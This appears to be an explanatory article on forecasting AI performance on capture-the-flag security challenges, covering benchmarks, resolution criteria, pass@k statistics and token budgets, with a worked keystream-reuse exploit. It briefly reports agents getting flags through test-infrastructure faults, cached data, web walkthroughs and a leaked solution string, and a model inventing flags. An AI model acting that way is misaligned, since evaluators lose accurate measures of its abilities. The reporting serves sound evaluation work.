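# Forecasting when AI systems will solve capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges

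## What capture-the-flag challenges are and how AI systems attempt them

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a computer security puzzle. Its creator builds a small program, website or encrypted message with a deliberate weakness and hides a secret string, the flag, behind it. Players who find and exploit the weakness can read the flag and submit it for points. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, traces the name to the outdoor game and notes that DEF CON, a hacker conference, has run a well-known competition since 1996. Students, hobbyists and professionals take part. Since 2023 researchers have given the same puzzles to language models, and forecasters have tried to predict how soon AI systems will solve the ones they cannot yet solve.

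### Flags, formats and categories

Flags usually follow a published pattern, such as the competition's name followed by text in braces, so solvers recognise them on sight. The text may be random characters or a short phrase, often a joke about the solution. Phrases are more fun, but a solver who has recovered half of one can sometimes guess the rest. Software compares the submitted flag with the stored one, so no judge has to read an explanation.

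Most events use the Jeopardy format, in which teams work on separate challenges in mostly any order and one team's success does not hinder another's. Each challenge consists of files to download, a remote server to attack, or both. In the attack-defence format, each team patches its own vulnerable services while breaking into its rivals' services. Organisers award points at regular intervals, typically only while a team's services stay up, so that teams cannot defend themselves by switching everything off. Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider attack-defence closer to real security work, but it is harder to run and rare in public events. It is also awkward for testing AI systems because the score depends on the opponents, whereas a Jeopardy challenge can be run again years later on a single machine.

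Jeopardy events sort their challenges into categories, five of which turn up almost everywhere:

- Cryptography challenges ask the solver to recover a message or a key by exploiting a mistake in the way someone used or programmed a cipher.
- Web challenges ask for an attack on a website, for example by typing database commands into a login form.
- Reverse engineering challenges supply a compiled program, usually without its source code, and ask the solver to work out what it does and where the flag lies.
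- Binary exploitation challenges, which competitors call "pwn", ask the solver to subvert a running program, for example by sending it more data than its memory buffer can hold.
- Forensics challenges supply a damaged file, a disk image or a recording of network traffic and ask the solver to find what it conceals.

The remaining challenges are classed as miscellaneous. These are more common at beginners' events, while harder events have more web, reverse engineering and binary exploitation challenges, which most resemble real attacks.

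### A beginner's challenge, step by step

"Easy Peasy" is a cryptography challenge from the 2021 edition of picoCTF, a competition and practice site that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. A competitor's published solution, CTFtime's *Easy Peasy*, shows the whole attack.

The cipher is a one-time pad. It uses an operation called XOR to combine each byte of the message with one byte of a long random key, the keystream. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same key again undoes the encryption. Nobody can break a one-time pad as long as no part of the key is used to encrypt more than one byte.

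Here the server holds 50,000 bytes of key. When a solver connects, it prints the 32-character flag, encrypted with the first 32 bytes, and then encrypts anything the solver types with the bytes that follow. Its mistake is to start again from the beginning of the key when the key runs out. The solver therefore sends 49,968 characters of filler to use up the rest of the key, then 32 letter As. The server encrypts the As with the same bytes it used on the flag.

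Write F for the flag, P for the known text (the As), K for the shared stretch of key and ⊕ for XOR. The solver now has two ciphertexts:

C₁ = F ⊕ K  
C₂ = P ⊕ K

XOR-ing both with the known text gives

C₁ ⊕ C₂ ⊕ P = F ⊕ K ⊕ P ⊕ K ⊕ P = F,

because K and P each appear twice and cancel. In the published run the first byte of the encrypted flag was 51 in hexadecimal and the first byte of the encrypted As was 23. The code for the letter A is 41, and 51 ⊕ 23 ⊕ 41 = 33, which is the code for the character "3". The flag's text does begin with a 3.

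The solver has to spot the wrap-around in the source code, know that reusing a pad makes the encryption breakable, and write a short Python script, none of which requires deep mathematics. Keystream reuse is a vulnerability class, a family of weaknesses that share a cause and a method of exploitation. Someone who has seen one example will find the next much easier.

### How an agent attempts a challenge

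A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt a challenge, it needs software that repeatedly runs the commands it writes and returns the results. A model running in this loop is called an agent, and the software, prompts and tools around it are its scaffold. Scaffolds can be very simple. InterCode, an environment from 2023, offers one function to run a command in a Linux shell and another to submit a flag. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) still bases its tests on these two functions.

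An agent attempting the keystream challenge would probably start by listing the files and printing the source code. It would then connect to the server, receive the encrypted flag, and write a script to send the filler and the As. If the script miscounts the filler by one character, the two stretches of key don't line up and the output is gibberish. That output goes back to the model, which corrects the script and runs it again. Once the output looks like a flag, the agent submits it. If the flag is wrong, InterCode's environment lets the agent try again.

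*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a test set built at Stanford University, describes the loop as three operations. At step t, the model takes its memory m_t and produces a response r_t, which contains an action a_t. The environment executes the action, moves to a new state s_t and returns an observation o_t. The scaffold then adds the response and the observation to the memory to form m_{t+1}. In the main experiments, the memory held only the opening instructions and the last three exchanges, and an agent working without hints had 15 steps per challenge. Before each command, the model also had to write a reflection on the last result, a plan, its current thinking and a log of earlier commands.

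Such details can decide whether a model solves a task. One Cybench task, It Has Begun, splits the flag into two pieces, one written backwards in a script and one in base64, a common way of encoding data as plain characters. With the reflection field, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model of 2024) decoded the second piece, described it as part of a flag, looked for the rest and solved the task. Without the extra fields, the same model submitted a wrong flag in all three attempts, each time after finding only the second piece. A few runs on one task are only anecdotal evidence, but they show why a score describes a model in a particular scaffold rather than the model alone.

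### The three public test sets

Three collections of past competition challenges recur in research on AI and CTFs.

The easiest benchmark is InterCode-CTF, which Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues introduced in *InterCode* (2023). It has 100 tasks from picoCTF, each made up of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. Every task runs in a container, a sealed-off software environment where destructive commands do no lasting harm. The creators took 3.5 minutes to solve a task on average, according to Zhang and colleagues. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues left out 15 tasks, 12 of them because they needed internet resources that were unavailable, so their 95% success rate is out of 85 tasks.

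*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) moves up to university-level challenges. It contains 200 challenges, validated by hand and drawn from 568 set at CSAW, New York University's annual cybersecurity event. Of the 200, 125 come from qualifying rounds and 75 from finals. The model receives the same description and files as the original competitors, but not the flag.

Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held from 2022 to 2024: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. In MOTP, one of the HKCert tasks, a login page requires a password and three one-time codes. The source code contains the username and password (both "admin") and checks the codes with a loose comparison, so an attacker can log in by sending the logical value "true" in place of each code. The agent has a copy of the files with a dummy flag, and must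 carry out the attack on a separate server to obtain the real one. Zhang and colleagues also broke tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains the credentials, so that an agent could earn partial credit. They call a run without these questions "unguided".

| | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | High school | University | Professional |
| Challenges | 100 | 200 | 40 |
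| Cryptography | 19 | 52 | 16 |
| Web | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 51 | 6 |
| Binary exploitation | 4 | 39 | 2 |
| Forensics | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Miscellaneous or general skills | 33 | 24 | 4 |
| Measure of difficulty | Points | Points, 1 to 500 | First solve time, 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes |

A benchmark's mix of categories affects which skills its score reflects. Two-fifths of Cybench's tasks are cryptography and only two tasks are binary exploitation, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a system can attack running programs. A third of InterCode-CTF's tasks test general skills.

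### Points and first solve time

Organisers usually indicate a challenge's difficulty with points. In NYU CTF Bench, the points reflect how hard the challenge's creators expected it to be. Other competitions lower a challenge's points as more teams solve it, so the final value reflects how many teams succeeded. In both cases, points can't be compared directly across events. Zhang and colleagues compared Cell, a challenge with the top difficulty rating in NYU CTF Bench, with tasks in their own benchmark, Cybench. They found it about as hard as a task that the fastest team had solved in 45 minutes. The hardest Cybench task took the fastest team more than 30 times as long.

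First solve time is how long the fastest human team took to solve a challenge in the original competition. It is based on what competitors did rather than what an organiser expected, and it is measured in the same unit at every event. Competitors also have a reason to hurry, since many events give a bonus or prize for "first blood", the first solve of a challenge. First solve times for the Cybench tasks cover a 747-fold range and are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

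The first-solve times are less precise than they look. SekaiCTF and Glacier announced first solves automatically, but HackTheBox published none, so Zhang and colleagues used the earliest timestamp among the eight teams that had solved every challenge. The time for MOTP required more inference. The organisers announced the first solves 4 hours 52 minutes into the event, but a second wave of challenges had opened at the four-hour mark. Because MOTP was labelled "easy", the researchers assumed that it belonged to the second wave and recorded 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the true time is more than five times as long.

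First solve time is also an imperfect measure of the work a challenge takes. The clock starts when the challenge opens, whether or not the team has begun on it, and several people may be working at once. Other things equal, the fastest of the 4,493 teams at HackTheBox is likely to be quicker than the fastest of the 831 at Glacier. First solve time is good enough for ranking challenges, but it does not measure how long a typical professional would need.

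### Why people forecast CTF results

CTF challenges are appealing for forecasting largely because a computer can check a flag instantly, so a forecast can have a clear answer. People have also attempted the same challenges in competitions, and their results provide a human baseline for AI systems.

However, a matching flag does not prove that the agent solved the puzzle as intended. In an early version of Cybench, one agent used a container command to enter the server that held the flag, and another recovered a flag from cached data. Zhang and colleagues blocked both methods. OpenAI accidentally gave its o1-preview model a broken challenge, and the model reached the flag through a fault in the test infrastructure.

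Automatic checking also makes CTFs convenient for training. Shao and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model could attempt challenges repeatedly and learn from its successes. Researchers later did a version of this with CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 challenges, by training agents on successful runs. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) objects that those runs were checked only for the flag, not for how the agent reached it. The convenience of training on CTFs is some reason to expect faster progress on them than on security work that no program can check.

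Developers and governments have a more direct interest in CTF challenges, because they treat the results as an early sign of hacking ability. By 2024 OpenAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, were both using the challenges to assess new models and sorting them into high-school, university and professional levels. Zhang and colleagues agree that carefully chosen challenges can be effective proxies for hacking ability. Still, a CTF challenge contains a weakness that its author put there, usually tests a single skill in a self-contained setting, and ends when the solver finds the flag. An intruder on a real network can't be sure that a usable weakness exists, may need to chain several together, and has to avoid being noticed by the network's defenders.

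## Wording a forecast question so that it can be settled

"When will AI systems solve CTF challenges?" can mean at least five things, each with its own answer. Forecasters deal with this by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the answer once the deadline arrives. Without them, two people who expect the same progress can give very different forecasts, and nobody can tell afterwards who was right.

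### Five questions in one

If the question is when any AI system will first solve one challenge of a stated difficulty, a single lucky run is enough to settle it, however many runs failed before. Luck matters less if the question is when a system will solve a set share of a fixed benchmark, such as 80% of Cybench's 40 tasks, and testers can repeat that measurement on every new model. But Cybench's tasks and solutions are public, so a later model's training data may include them.

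Challenges in a live event are new to the competitors. A forecaster can ask when a system will solve all of them or when it will take first place, and neither result implies the other. A winner may leave several challenges unsolved. At the 2026 BSidesSF competition in San Francisco, 16 teams solved every challenge, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), so solving them all was not enough to win. Competitors there were working with language models, so the result is weak evidence of what a model could do without people.

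How a question is settled also depends on which event it names. The DEF CON talk *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025) described how Anthropic's model Claude placed in the top 3% worldwide at picoCTF, a high-school competition, but made up flags when it got stuck at PlaidCTF. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that the agent of that name took first place in a live competition. That result would settle a question about winning "a CTF event", but a forecaster who had the DEF CON final in mind would object.

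The broadest form of the question is when AI systems will be able to solve any new challenge at reasonable cost. No number of successes can prove that a system has this ability, because it could still fail the next challenge, and one failure would disprove it. A question writer can make the question answerable by choosing a sample in advance. For example, a system might have to solve at least 95 of the next 100 challenges from five named events, spending no more than $500 on each.

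### What the writer has to decide

"AI system" may mean one model, one model in a particular scaffold, or several models whose solves are counted together. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an entry in an AI security competition that solved eight challenges in one phase and ten more in another, where it used several frontier models. One system solved these 18 challenges only if the whole entry counts as one system. Developers also test models before releasing them, so the question writer has to decide whether unreleased models count. The deadline could apply to the model's release, the test, or the publication of the score.

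Human help is harder to define. 0ca called the human role in the entry "purely supervisory", but it included restarting agents and encouraging them to continue. Restarting a stuck agent means deciding when to abandon one approach and try another, which can affect the score. 0ca published full records of the runs, so outsiders can check what the human did. A stricter rule would let people set up the agent but forbid any message to it after the challenge opens.

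The number of attempts can determine whether a score is eligible. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists OpenAI's professional CTF results, which count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in any of 12 attempts, so they can't settle a question that allows only ten. Over a longer period, the limit may matter less than improvements in the models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on Cybench with one attempt per task than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten.

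Somebody also has to certify the result. The KalmarCTF competition had a separate scoreboard for teams that declared little use of language models, but according to sylvie's *ritsec 2026*, it relied on the teams to police themselves. Outside certifiers carry a different risk, because they can change what they report. The AI Digest survey described below included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and the organisers had to void the question.

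Contamination is easiest to handle before the test. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* barred internet searches and any earlier access to the problems. Its deadline was one month after the olympiad, which left time to publish results but little time for solutions to enter a model's training data. A CTF question could work the same way by counting only challenges from a future event.

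### The AI Digest question on Cybench

AI Digest, a publisher of explainers on AI, ran a forecasting survey with the AI Futures Project, a research group, from November 2024 to January 2025. The survey included a question on the best score on Cybench by 31 December 2025. The Manifold page *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* reproduces that question's criteria in full. On Manifold, people trade on the answers to forecast questions, mainly with play money.

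*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) defined the score as a percentage of "Cybench's original 40 tasks", meaning the set in the August 2024 paper, even if its creators later changed it. It had no rule for scores based on only some of the tasks, which turned out to be common. For example, notes by hugobowne on Anthropic's 2026 report about its Claude Mythos Preview model record a score of 0.89 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 tasks, because infrastructure problems had ruled out the other five. The score is 89% if those five are left out, but about 78% (0.89 × 35 ÷ 40) if they count as failures. These figures fall under different answers on Manifold, where traders chose between bands such as 75% to 85% and 87.5% to 97.5%. The criteria also don't specify whether a score published in 2026 can count for a model released in 2025.

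Any AI system counted if it worked "within realistic deployment constraints", and its developers could use any tools and scaffold. The criteria don't define those constraints or mention unreleased models. However, the organisers listed OpenAI's o3 as the leader on a mathematics benchmark before its release, which suggests that they would have accepted unreleased models here too.

The organisers allowed a system up to ten attempts at each task, reasoning that CTF teams can usually submit more than one flag, though rarely an unlimited number. They allowed only one attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because working programmers can't check their answers against the hidden tests. The comparison with CTF teams is loose, because a human team submits several guesses in the course of one long effort, while researchers who report ten attempts usually mean ten fresh runs. A model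 that takes a wrong approach can therefore start again up to nine times, with no memory of earlier runs. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a companion to a scenario of rapid AI progress, also sets a limit of ten attempts.

**Unfair advantages.** The criteria barred any "systematic unfair advantage" over the human competitors, such as internet access that they lacked. Competitors in online events can normally search the web, but agents tested after the event can also find walkthroughs published since. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents searching the internet for Cybench flags and walkthroughs. A strict referee would probably reject solves obtained this way, but the criteria mention only internet access in general.

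The computing power used on a task could cost no more than a human's wages for the same work. Binksmith and colleagues gave human costs in dollars for the survey's question on machine-learning research, but for Cybench they gave only first solve times, without wages or team sizes. At an assumed $100 an hour, the limit for the slowest task, which took 24 hours 54 minutes, would be $2,490 if one person worked throughout, or $12,450 for a team of five. For the fastest, which took two minutes, it would be about $3.30 for one person. The organisers had already had this problem in mathematics, where they marked o3's score as unconfirmed because they had to guess its cost.

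If training contamination had substantially raised a score, the organisers could adjust or disqualify it. Adjusting it would require estimating what the model would have scored without the contamination, and the criteria don't include a method for doing so. The clause also covers only training data, so it would not apply to a case CAISI discovered in which agents had found a solution string accidentally left in a Cybench configuration file.

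The question named AI Digest as the source that would decide the result. This clause did the most to make the question answerable, because a named referee can settle disputes that the other clauses leave open. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which the research organisation Epoch AI wrote with the survey's organisers, gives the outcome as 82%, well above the median forecast. The score is for unguided runs. It does not match a whole number of tasks out of 40, since 32 would be 80% and 33 would be 82.5%. Rounding, an average over several runs or a smaller set of tasks could each explain the difference.

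An outcome of 82% falls within Manifold's 75% to 85% band, so the fraction made no difference. A score of 86% would have fallen between two bands. A revised figure can also change the answer, as happened with the survey's question on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Epoch AI first published 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* settled on 70% to 80%, one band above the one containing the original figure.

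The copies of the Cybench question were not resolved as cleanly. Manifold also ran a version for cash prizes, but it closed all such markets early in 2025. It settled this one in February, more than ten months before the deadline, by dividing the payout among all six answers. The play-money version stayed open, and its criteria point to the 75% to 85% band. *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, was scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2026. In July 2026 Metaculus still displayed an estimate and no result.

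### The Manifold question on a 400-point challenge

Manifold's *400-point pwn solved by an LLM by 2025* is about the first time a language model solves a hard binary exploitation challenge. "By 2025" could mean before the year began or before it ended. The market had a closing date of 1 January and was still open in September 2025, so its creator must have meant the end of the year.

The question's creator defined difficulty by points. According to the question, binary exploitation challenges in most competitions that lead to the DEF CON final range from 100 points for beginner ones to 400 for those that weed out weaker teams. But points aren't comparable across events, and in some events a challenge loses points each time a team solves it. A challenge there could drop below 400 because AI agents had become good at it.

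The main condition was that the model do "the bulk of the intellectual work". The creator ruled that a model could use a debugger or a program that solves logical constraints, since people use those tools too, but that a solve would not count if a human supplied most of the insight through careful prompts. Many real cases fall in between. For example, a human might tell an agent which function contains the bug, and the agent might then spend six hours writing the exploit. The agent would have done most of the work, measured by time, but the human may have done the hardest part.

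Solutions produced after the competition could count if someone could plausibly have found them within a 48-hour event. This allows for slow publication of results, but it also lets in old challenges whose solutions are already online. The question has no rule about contamination. It also doesn't limit attempts or cost, or name an outside source.

In September 2025, with less than four months left, traders put the chance of a yes at 47%. A price so near even odds may have reflected doubt about both the models and how the creator would read the wording, although prices in a small market are weak evidence of either. Whichever way the creator settled the question, another fair-minded judge could have decided differently about the same solve.

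### One result under four wordings

One hypothetical question is whether an AI system will solve at least 80% of Cybench's 40 tasks, or 32 tasks, by the deadline. In this example, a developer reports a system that made ten attempts at every task, solving 28 tasks on the first attempt and 36 in at least one of the ten. The ten attempts at each task together cost three times as much as a human would, so if every attempt cost the same, one attempt cost 0.3 times as much as a human.

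| Rule in the question | Score that counts | At least 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ten attempts, no cost limit | 36 of 40, or 90% | Yes |
| First attempt only, no cost limit | 28 of 40, or 70% | No |
| Up to ten attempts; reject the result if they cost more than a human | None | No |
| Up to ten attempts; count only those that the human price would pay for | Between 28 and 36 of 40 | Unknown |

Under the last rule the system gets three attempts, which together cost 0.9 times the human price. It passes if the second and third attempts solved at least four tasks beyond the original 28, but nobody can check that without a record of each attempt. The AI Digest cost clause could mean either of the last two rules, or it could mean that only the successful attempt counts towards the cost. That attempt cost less than a human, so the score would again be 90%.

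### A checklist for published forecasts

A reader should be able to answer these questions from the forecast's own wording:

- Which challenges or event does it cover, and what happens if the tester cannot run them all?
- Which systems count, and does the deadline apply to the release, the test or the published score?
- What may a human do once the attempt has begun?
- How many attempts are allowed, and is an attempt a fresh run or a submitted flag?
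- What is the cost limit in dollars, and does it include failed attempts?
- What happens if the solution was in the training data, on the web or in the test files?
- Who decides, by what date, and what happens if they revise the figure or stop publishing it?

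## Measuring how often a model solves challenges

Forecasts of when AI systems will solve a set of challenges usually start from the share they solve now. Testers measure that share by running an agent on each challenge and counting the flags it finds. The result depends on how long the agent may work, how many times it may try and which challenges the testers leave out.

### The procedure

A careful test follows these steps in order:

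1. Isolate the environment. Zhang and colleagues run the Cybench agent in a container with Kali Linux, a version of Linux used for security testing, and put each challenge's server in a separate container on a shared network. Blocking the internet keeps published solutions out of reach.
2. Confirm that each challenge is solvable. Many public challenges don't work as published, because they depend on many files and servers. Zhang and colleagues added a script to every Cybench task that carries out the solution, and software reruns these scripts automatically.
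3. Fix the scaffold and the budget before seeing any results. The budget may be a cap on turns, tokens, time or money. A tester who raises the cap for one model after a disappointing run is no longer comparing models on equal terms.
4. Make several attempts at each challenge, resetting the agent and its environment in between. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time.
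5. Check the flags by exact comparison. The tester has to decide beforehand whether a flag counts if it appears in a command's output but the agent never submits it. In Cybench it does.
6. Read the transcripts, which record every command and its output. They show whether the agent found the flag by exploiting the weakness, and whether a failed attempt ended because of the puzzle or because of a faulty tool.
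7. Report the score together with its uncertainty, the budget, the number of attempts and any tasks left out.

### One attempt or several

Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in a single attempt, averaged over the tasks. Testers can estimate it by running each task many times, so that a task solved in 12 of 30 runs contributes 0.4 to the average. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least one of k attempts.

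For a single task, the two are linked by a simple formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 10% and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Testers have to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because putting a benchmark's average pass@1 into the formula gives too high an answer whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's average pass@1 is 10% on each of two benchmarks. On the first, it has a 10% chance of solving every task, so ten attempts raise its score to 65%. On the second, it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its score stays at 10% after ten attempts.

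The error can be large. On InterCode-CTF, Turtayev and colleagues found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved 40 of 85 tasks (47%) with one attempt at each. From that rate, the formula predicts that ten attempts at each task would solve 99.8% of them. GPT-4 actually solved 53 (62%) with ten attempts, because it had little or no chance of solving many of the others.

A tester who has made more than k attempts can use all of them. If a task has n attempts, of which c succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

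pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For three successes in 30 attempts and k = 10, this gives 72%. Putting the observed 10% into the simpler formula gives 65%, which is too low on average because the observed rate is itself uncertain.

The right measure depends on the forecasting question. If a user can easily retry after failing and a computer can recognise success, pass@10 is closer than pass@1 to what a determined user could achieve. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives an example from CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in real software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% with a limit of $2 per vulnerability. With 30 attempts and no such limit, it reproduced the vulnerabilities in 66.7% of programs, and each set of 30 attempts cost about $45. Pass@1 is more informative for a live competition,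 where time is short and several teams are racing for the same flag.

Best-of-k scores should not appear in the same trend line as single-attempt scores with a fixed budget. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, objects to putting them on the same axis. One solution is to report the score for each value of k, as *Cyber-Zero* (2025) does from one to five.

### The error on a 40-task score

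If a model solves a share p of n tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For a score of 82% on 40 tasks, it is

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 points. A range of two standard errors either side runs from 70% to 94%. A model that would solve 75% of all such challenges could easily score 82% on a particular 40.

This error comes from chance in both which tasks ended up in the benchmark and how each attempt went. More attempts reduce only the second source. Suppose a model always solves 28 of the 40 tasks, never solves two, and has a 48% chance of solving each of the other ten. Its expected score is 82%. The standard error is 6.1 points with one attempt per task, and more attempts can't reduce it below 4.6 points because the benchmark still has only 40 tasks.

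A forecast question about Cybench itself concerns just those 40 tasks, so only chance variation between attempts matters. In the same example, this variation makes the score uncertain by about 4 points with one attempt per task and 0.7 points with 30. The 6-point figure is right for generalising from Cybench to other professional-level challenges, but too wide for predicting whether a repeat of the test would give the same score.

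Even when generalising beyond these tasks, 6 points probably understates the uncertainty. The formula treats the tasks as independent random draws, but 17 of Cybench's tasks come from one HackTheBox event and may share authors and design habits. It also leaves out errors that would affect every task alike, such as a weak scaffold, a tight budget or published solutions in the training data.

Choosing the best of several scores adds another error that the formula doesn't cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 explains that, for many tests of dangerous capabilities, the company reports the result from whichever version of the model scored highest during development. That is sensible for a safety assessment, which should not miss a capability, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck.

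Published error bars don't always show sampling error. On HAL, a leaderboard at Princeton University, they show the lowest and highest scores across runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 17.5% in both runs, so its error bar is plus or minus zero, although the standard error of that score on a sample of 40 tasks is about 6 points.

If two models attempt the same tasks, testers can measure the difference between their scores more precisely than either score alone. A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and comparing the models task by task cancels out this shared difficulty. *CT0* uses a paired bootstrap for such comparisons, which redraws the tasks at random many times, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the models on each draw. The spread of those differences shows how much the gap depends on the choice of tasks.

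### InterCode-CTF: from 29% to 95% in nine months

Solve rates reported in 2023 and 2024 on InterCode-CTF, the set of 100 high-school challenges, differ by more than sampling error can explain. According to Turtayev and colleagues, the benchmark's creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40%. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported 29% for its Gemini 1.0 model. EnIGMA, a scaffold with special tools for running interactive programs, reached 72% in September 2024. In December, Turtayev and his colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, reported 95% with what they called a plain agent.

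The paper reports results for several combinations on the same 85 tasks, so readers can estimate how much newer models, repeated attempts and the scaffold each contributed to the solve rate.

| Scaffold | Model | Attempts per task | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, close to InterCode's own | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
| Baseline | GPT-4 | 10 | 53 |
| Baseline | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Baseline | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
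| Baseline | o1-preview | 1 | 49 |
| Improved | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| Improved | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 5 | 81 |

Newer models did not always solve more tasks. With the baseline scaffold and one attempt, GPT-4o solved 14 fewer tasks than the older GPT-4, while o1-preview solved nine more. Going from one attempt to ten added 13 tasks for GPT-4 and 17 for GPT-4o. The scaffold made the biggest difference. GPT-4o solved 43 tasks with ten attempts in the baseline scaffold and 79 with five attempts in the improved one.

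The improvements were simple. The baseline agent had ten turns and saw only its last five exchanges and the first 500 characters of any output. The improved agent had up to 30 turns and saw its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each output. It also had more security tools and a fixed format for its commands, wrote down its reasoning before each action, and paused once to plan. When the researchers removed these features one at a time, the number of tasks solved fell from 81 to 73 without the fixed format, to 77 with only ten turns, and to 78 without the planning step or without the extra tools. Most of these differences are small enough to be luck, and no single feature explains the gain of 36 tasks.

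Some of the gain may be specific to this benchmark. The researchers improved the agent after reading logs of its attempts, for example by installing packages it had tried to use. This is good elicitation, but it also fits the scaffold to the tasks they then scored it on. They also suspected partial contamination, though they believed the improvement was real.

Palisade scored 95% on 85 tasks, and EnIGMA scored 72% on 100. Counting the 15 tasks omitted from Palisade's set as failures lowers its score to 81% and cuts its lead from 23 points to nine.

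Nobody can divide the whole rise from 29% to 95% in this way, because Turtayev and colleagues did not run Gemini 1.0, or report GPT-4, in the improved scaffold. Still, their results suggest that DeepMind's 29% was a poor measure of what models could do in 2024. It showed only that a model could solve at least 29% of the challenges with that scaffold and budget. Turtayev and colleagues cite a similar case from Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers who redesigned an agent and raised scores on one of Meta's tests of buffer overflows, a type of memory error, from 5% to 100%.

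A scaffold that helps one model may hurt another. On Cybench, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a more realistic terminal in one experiment and web search in another. In both, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the standard scaffold, and GPT-4o did worse. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that matching the scaffold to the model changed results by a factor of up to 2.6 in attack-defence events. Using the same scaffold for every model makes a test consistent, but the ranking may still be unfair.

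### Token budgets

In 2024, Palisade's agent failed a few tasks because of the turn limit. Newer models can work productively for much longer, so a tight budget now underestimates their ability by more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, each ran some of their private challenges with unusually large budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, until recently, extra budget rarely changed results because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 onward could make use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

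Every doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of challenges at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The budget increases 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5 points. Further gains quickly become expensive, but an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely.

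*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work at AISI to other subjects and included 71 CTF challenges. Ten models, released from April 2025 to April 2026, made five attempts at each challenge, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. At an average of $10 per attempt, this would cost about $3,550 per model. When an agent's record grew too long for the model to read at once, software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The agent also learned whether it had completed the task, so it could continue after submitting a wrong flag. A test that ends each attempt at the first wrong flag would give lower scores for the same models and budget.

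Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the token budget affects the measured pace of progress as well as the level. AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation. Tasks that take a skilled person longer also require more tokens from an agent, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which are where newer models have the most room to improve. AISI estimated the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time. For models from the past year, the upward trend in this length was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

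AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for part of its work. It acknowledges that the cap and a simple scaffold artificially lower success rates, but without the cap, models solve so much of the test set that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. A low, constant budget can be useful for comparing models over time, as long as nobody mistakes the result for the most a model can do.

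*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench also rose with budget, though by very different amounts for different models. It took completed attempts and calculated what the scores would have been if each attempt had stopped at a lower budget. This avoids rerunning the test at every budget and removes the random variation between separate attempts. On a test of defensive security work, larger budgets did not reliably bring higher scores, so the pattern may not hold outside offensive puzzles. An agent that knew its budget was small might also work differently from one whose attempt was cut short only in the analysis.

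### What spoils a score

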